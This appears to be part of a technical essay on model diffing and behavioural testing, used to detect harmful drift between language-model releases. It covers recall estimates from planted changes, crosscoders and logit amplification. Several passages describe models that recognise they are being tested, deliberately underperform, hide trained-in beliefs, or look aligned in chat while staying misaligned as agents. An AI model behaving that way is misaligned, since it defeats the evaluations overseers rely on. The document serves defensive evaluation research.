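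Every model answers every question twice. Since both sets of answers come from the same model, any difference between them is noise, and its size shows how large a real change must be to stand out. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, a change that the test would detect 80% of the time. Halving it requires four times as many questions.

On the questions about resources, the smallest detectable change was between about 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so an update that made a model comply with ten more harmful requests in every hundred could easily go undetected. Behaviour that appears once in a million conversations is far too rare for such a test to detect.

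Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create drift of known strength; he did not test provider updates. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and he tested it with reasoning on and off. He also measured how far its activations had moved along a direction associated with seeking power. The table gives that movement as a share of the movement after fully harmful training, and the drift as the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers.

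| Harmful share of training data | Internal movement | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 49% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | 71% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | 94% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With 75% harmful data, the model passed the test in its normal reasoning mode but had drifted by 30 points when it answered directly. The internal measurement detected the change. This is good evidence for examining the internals of a new release even when its test results match the previous release's.

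Training on correct advice alone also shifted the model along the power-seeking direction, without making it more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Kaplan could separate the two effects because he had an otherwise identical model trained on correct advice. Developers of an ordinary release seldom have such a model for comparison, so they would struggle to tell what a given internal shift means.

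Behavioural tests may also mislead if a model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and internal evidence might help with this. Kaplan cites an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's safety testing. An outside evaluator declined to assess the model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, answers to questions that looked more like tests drifted no less than answers to other questions, but he did not study a model that hides its drift on purpose.

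### New architectures and new pretraining

A new architecture can make some comparisons impossible. Sheng and Lu could not compute representation drift for two of the five updates they studied, because those updates changed the length of the activation vector. They treated a sixth update, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a separate case. Llama 3 was much stronger, and its larger vocabulary (128,256 tokens, up from 32,000) meant that the two versions' token probabilities were not directly comparable.

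Vectors of equal length don't guarantee a meaningful comparison. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch and it ends up with exactly the old version's concepts and behaviour, but represents them in a rotated space:

$$h^{\text{new}} = R\, h^{\text{old}}$$

Here $R$ is a rotation that the new version's later layers undo. The difference between the old and new activations would be large, even though the outputs are the same.

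A crosscoder can match features despite such a rotation. But when the two models' vectors have different lengths, say 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, researchers can't calculate the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors, so they can't check whether a shared feature has changed direction. They are left mainly with the list of exclusive latents.

New pretraining also removes the best reason to expect small effects, which is that an update starts from the old weights. If the diff lists no change in some part of a model trained from scratch, the reviewer knows only that the dictionary captured no difference there. The reviewer can no longer argue that the two versions' reconstruction errors mostly cancel, because one can't be subtracted from the other.

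A short list of changed features would be surprising for such a pair. It would more likely result from a strict filter or the bias towards shared latents than from a close match between the models.

Experience with small updates may not carry over to large ones either. In the five main updates, the correct MMLU-Pro answers that the old version gave with low confidence were the most likely to be lost, and low confidence predicted the losses with a score of 0.74 to 0.84. For Llama 2 to Llama 3 the score was 0.30, which means that high-confidence answers were more likely to be lost. This estimate is imprecise because Llama 2 gave few correct answers. Still, a developer who had learned from small updates to recheck only the low-confidence answers would have been checking the ones less likely to be lost.

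A new architecture does not necessarily change behaviour much. Qwen3's activations differ in size from Qwen2.5's, but its average accuracy rose by only 4 points. On MMLU-Pro, it lost almost the same share of correct answers as Llama 3.1, whose activations are the same size as its predecessor's. Successive models from one company may well resemble each other because the company trains them on similar data towards similar goals. Sheng and Lu could measure this resemblance from the models' answers even when they could not compare activations.

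## What evidence would support a continuity claim

A developer who wants to rely on a short diff can test completeness, effect size and coverage on its own release. Completeness matters most, because finding no harmful change is weak evidence unless the method would usually detect one.

### How far a clean diff lowers the risk

Call a diff clean if reviewers find nothing in it that worries them. Suppose 5% of updates carry a harmful change, and reviewers raise an alert on 10% of harmless updates. If $r$ is the recall, here the share of harmful changes that lead to an alert, then

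$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05\,(1 - r)}{0.05\,(1 - r) + 0.95 \times 0.9}$$

| Recall | Risk after a clean diff | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 33% | 3.8% | 15% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

If reviewers raise alerts on 10% of harmful updates and 10% of harmless ones, a diff that raises no alert leaves the risk of a harmful update at 5%. The number of changed features on the list does not affect this result.

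False alarms also matter, but less. Suppose a more sensitive method raises recall from 60% to 90% and also flags half of all harmless updates. The risk after a clean diff falls from 2.3% to about 1.0%, but the developer has to investigate about half of its releases.

### Planting known changes

To estimate recall, a developer can train a known change into each of several copies of the new version, then compare every copy with the old version exactly as it would for a release. Reviewers have to find the planted change among everything else the update changed, and they should not know what the developer planted. Some copies should have only harmless extra training, to measure the false alarm rate.

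Auditors have done poorly in some exercises of this kind. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and classified one of the five correctly. In another, researchers trained a model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly, and then to hide this. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) Some teams failed to work out what was wrong even after tens of hours of research.

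Kocher and colleagues tried their own method on an open copy of that model. The method compares logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it notes the tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often it noted them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" for the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing it.

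A recall of one third would lower the risk in the example only to 3.8%, and that recall is generous because the researchers already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would learn that the training involved a programming language, but not that the model believes reward models penalise a particular feature of it.

The number of planted changes limits the recall a developer can claim. The Delta-Crosscoder found all ten of its planted changes, but at 95% confidence its recall could still be as low as 74%, which puts the risk of a missed change after a clean diff at up to 1.5%. To support a claim of 90% recall at the same confidence, a method must find 29 out of 29 planted changes, or 45 out of 46.

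The strength of the changes matters as well as their number. A developer could plant changes of increasing strength, as Kaplan did by varying the share of harmful advice, to find the weakest one its diff can detect. It should also repeat some of the training runs. When Kaplan repeated a run with another random seed, some internal readings changed by about 20% of the full effect, whereas resampling the test prompts changed them by 1% to 3%.

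Even a good score may not carry over to changes from ordinary training, because narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore advises researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour. Mixing makes the test harder, but Kocher and colleagues' method still found more relevant tokens than the earlier activation method at every mixture they tried, including two parts web text to one part planted material.

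*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about transfer. Its method exaggerates the logit difference between two versions as the model writes, and it recovers planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. The paper reports that this also works on fine-tuning with real material from a particular domain, but a release usually involves much more varied training. The language model that wrote the planted documents also kept reusing the same fictional persona, which was a giveaway.

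Testing a diff on deliberately planted changes is more conclusive when the diff fails than when it succeeds. If it misses planted changes, then finding few changed features in a real update is weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. If it finds them all, the developer has measured its recall for changes of that kind, but still has to argue that harmful changes in a real update would resemble the planted ones.

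### Comparing a model with itself

A method designed to find small differences might find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues tested for this with the two identical Llama copies mentioned earlier. The relative decoder norms all stayed close to 0.5, and none of the non-shared latents passed the checks, which involved steering with the latent and reading the texts that activate it most.

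This check is useful, and any diffing method should pass it, but identical copies are the easiest case because the activation difference is zero on every token. The result is weak evidence about the 10% false alarm rate in the example, which concerns harmless updates that do change the model. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that current methods can't distinguish this from the arrival of a new feature. They therefore treat features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses that need further validation. Testing copies that have had harmless extra training would show how often such changes mislead reviewers.

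The check also has to suit the method. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance, so the developer should count the entries that remain after filtering and steering.

Behavioural tests need the same control, a comparison of a model with itself. When Kaplan compared 40 model configurations with themselves on the questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance.

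### Adding the listed changes to the old version

If the list explains how behaviour changed, then adding the listed changes to the old version should make it behave like the new one. For two versions that share an activation space, the patched activation is

$$\tilde h(x) = h^{\text{old}}(x) + \sum_{j \in L} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the set of latents on the list. The old version's later layers then process $\tilde h$, and the patched model writes its own answers. If $D$ measures how much two models differ in behaviour, the share of the gap that the list closes is

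$$C = 1 - \frac{D(\text{patched}, \text{new})}{D(\text{old}, \text{new})}$$

Suppose the old and new versions differ on 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests, with one refusing and the other complying. If the patched model differs from the new version on 15, the listed features account for 70% of the difference. The developer should read and report the 15 remaining requests, because something outside the list affects them.

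The developer should compare responses to individual requests rather than overall refusal rates. Suppose the old version complies with 10 requests, and the new version complies with those and 50 more. The patched model also complies with 60, but only 40 of them are the same as the new version's. The new and patched models have the same refusal rate but differ on 40 requests, so the patch closed only 20% of the original 50-request gap. Because answers vary from run to run, the developer should also compare repeated runs of the new version to see how much of the disagreement is noise.

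The existing evidence falls short of this test. Kassem and colleagues steered an original Llama model with the latent for false facts about baking, and the model then agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. This shows that the latent's direction can produce the behaviour, but not how much of the actual change the latent explains, because the researchers choose the steering strength. Adding the misalignment latent to the original model also worked better than subtracting it from the fine-tuned one, so a developer should test both. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, all the latents together removed only 59% of the KL divergence over full responses.

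An update can be dangerous even when $C$ is high. If the new version complies with 50 more dangerous requests and the list explains all of them, the developer knows the cause, but the update is still dangerous. The premise that the effects are small needs evidence that the gap itself, $D(\text{old}, \text{new})$, is small for each kind of severe behaviour separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful training moved the combined score on seven dimensions of alignment by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

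A developer who finds no difference between the models should report how large a difference their tests could have missed. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. This bound applies only to the settings tested, because drift may appear only when reasoning is off, as it did in the Qwen model described earlier.

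### Language models that describe the differences

A set of test questions measures only what its designers thought of. A language model can instead read the answers of both versions and describe how they differ, which requires no access to the weights. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested such a method on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

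1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences.
2. Software converts each listed difference into a vector and groups similar ones together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as that one version gives shorter answers.
4. The hypothesis names the version to which most of the group's differences point. The researchers discard a group if less than 65% of its differences agree.

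A judge model then evaluates the hypotheses by reading answers to 500 new prompts, without being told which version each hypothesis names. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the described behaviour in at least one answer and picks one version as showing it more. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the version the hypothesis names. Kempf and colleagues also report how many hypotheses the judge accepts on the original prompts, and three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is.

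Earlier work combined frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$ into one score, equivalent to $f(2a - 1)$. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right version scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right version only 55% of the time. The difference between them matters for safety because a severe behaviour may be rare but unmistakable.

The researchers compared this language-model method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder method runs both versions' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds latents that are active more often on one version's answers. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language model produced more abstract hypotheses. For example, it produced the hypothesis that one version used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method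 found more pipe and hyphen characters.

| Models compared | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found harmful advice. Only the language model noticed that average answers had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. |
| Gemma, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Neither found the assumption. Both found shorter and less detailed answers. |
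| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found more tables and headings in the newer version. Manual checks showed tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. |

In the Gemini comparison, which concerns a real release, the language-model method averaged 63% accuracy and the autoencoder method averaged 72%. Both averaged over 87% on the two models with planted behaviour. This is some direct evidence that success on planted changes overstates how well the methods work on real ones.

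None of the five criteria measures recall, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge. The grouping step is especially likely to miss rare behaviour, because a difference that appears in only one pair of answers can't form a group. A developer using this method for safety should have a person or another model check each difference for harm before grouping.

### Choosing inputs for the comparison

The failure with the Gemma model shows how hard it is to choose the right inputs. Its hidden assumption that the user was female appeared when a user asked what to wear to a wedding, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts suitable for bringing it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these from both versions, and fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user. A search through nearly 20,000 prompts found 513 that looked especially suitable,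 but these also showed no clear difference between the versions. The judges sometimes labelled almost identical answers differently, which may partly explain the result, but choosing ordinary prompts on a suitable subject was still not enough to reveal the assumption.

Testing on varied text helps reveal changes. When Kocher and colleagues switched from ordinary web text to Spanish or multilingual text, their method found words for colours, which pointed to a planted claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing them. School maths problems revealed a claim about writing probabilities as odds. A release check should therefore cover many languages, technical fields and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It should also test the model with reasoning on and off.

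The comparison needs to include agentic tasks as well as chat. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent. A developer can have both versions carry out long tasks in an isolated environment, then run each version over the recorded sessions of both, so that the diff includes the later steps of those tasks.

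Searching for disagreement is another option. Kempf and colleagues scored each token in an answer by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{KL}}{H_{\text{old}} + H_{\text{new}}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a version's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. A high score means that both versions are confident but predict different things. At the highest-scoring tokens, the researchers had each version continue the answer 20 times. The differences they found were mostly about formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. The inputs with the most disagreement are therefore not necessarily those with the most important disagreement. A developer should run the search within categories of dangerous requests, where even a modest difference may matter.

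To bring out behaviour that is rare even on the right prompt, researchers can exaggerate the difference between the versions while the model writes. With logits $\ell$ and a strength $\alpha$, the model samples from

$$\ell^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell^{\text{new}} - \ell^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Suppose an update raises the probability of the token that begins a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. With normal sampling, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability to about one in 100, so 300 attempts are enough. Kocher and colleagues warn that this technique needs careful tuning, because amplification strong enough to bring out a very unlikely token may also make the text incoherent. The amplified model also misbehaves more often than the real one, so testers must measure the real rate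 separately.

The developer needs a random sample of real use to bound how often a behaviour occurs overall, and targeted inputs to look for behaviour that would be unacceptable even once. Finding nothing on 100,000 hand-picked prompts doesn't bound the rate among users, because the rule of three applies only to random samples.

### Whether the checks miss the same changes

The earlier calculation, in which adding a diff to the ordinary tests cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, assumed that the two checks miss harmful changes independently. A planting test can check this assumption. Suppose a developer plants 100 changes and runs both checks on every copy:

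| | Tests find the change | Tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Diff finds the change | 78 | 2 |
| Diff misses it | 12 | 8 |

The tests miss 10 of 100 harmful changes, and the diff misses 20. If the misses were independent, about two changes would escape both checks, but here eight do. If 5% of updates are harmful, the risk of an undetected harmful update is 0.4% with both checks, only slightly lower than the 0.5% with the tests alone.

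A feature comparison and a behavioural test can both miss the same change for several reasons. If both checks use the same prompts and none of those prompts triggers the changed behaviour, both may miss it. If one language model labels the features and also judges the answers, its blind spots affect both results. Rare behaviour is also hard to detect with either check.

The comparison by Kempf and colleagues can't show how far internal and behavioural checks overlap, because both methods used only finished answers and the autoencoder processed the internals of Llama, not those of the models under comparison. The researchers think access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed the hidden assumption, but they did not test this.

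Kaplan's results are better evidence that internal and behavioural checks can fail in different ways. The internal readings detected drift that Qwen's answers with reasoning on did not show, but they also reacted to harmless training. For Llama, however, internal readings and behaviour changed together, and testing Qwen with reasoning off revealed most of what the internal readings had. An internal check can therefore add information, but how much depends on the model and on how thorough the behavioural tests already are.

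### Matching the standard to the waiver

A developer could object that no release would meet all these requirements. Nobody can test every input, and measuring recall on natural changes requires knowing what those changes are. Training dozens of altered copies of a frontier model would be expensive. Most ordinary safety tests have never gone through a planting test either, so requiring one for the diff may seem unfair.

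The objection succeeds against any demand for proof that no new severe behaviour exists. It is much weaker against a standard that requires more evidence the more the developer wants to give up. A developer who uses the diff only to decide what to examine first gives up nothing, and needs no evidence beyond the diff. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training, which required no claim of continuity.

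A developer who wants to drop a test should show that the diff finds at least as many of the relevant changes as the test does. At 95% confidence, the number of planted changes it must find without a miss rises steeply:

| Share of relevant changes that the dropped test finds | Planted changes the diff must find |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 out of 3 |
| 50% | 5 out of 5 |
| 90% | 29 out of 29 |
| 99% | 299 out of 299 |

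Replacing a weak or redundant test therefore requires little evidence. Dropping the only strong test for a severe risk, or the external evaluation that the EU code waives for sufficiently similar models, should require much more. Running the same planted changes through the existing tests would answer the complaint about unfairness. If the diff detects more of them than a test does, replacing that test may be reasonable for changes of that kind.

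Cost is a constraint, but a developer can reduce it. The token method of Kocher and colleagues needs no dictionary and by default uses only the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, so comparing 29 copies takes little compute once they exist. A developer could also start with small changes to smaller models from the same family, but would then have to show that the results hold for the larger one.

Small changes can add up over several releases, so the developer should compare each release with the last version that passed the full set of tests. It should repeat those tests once the accumulated difference exceeds a limit it set in advance.
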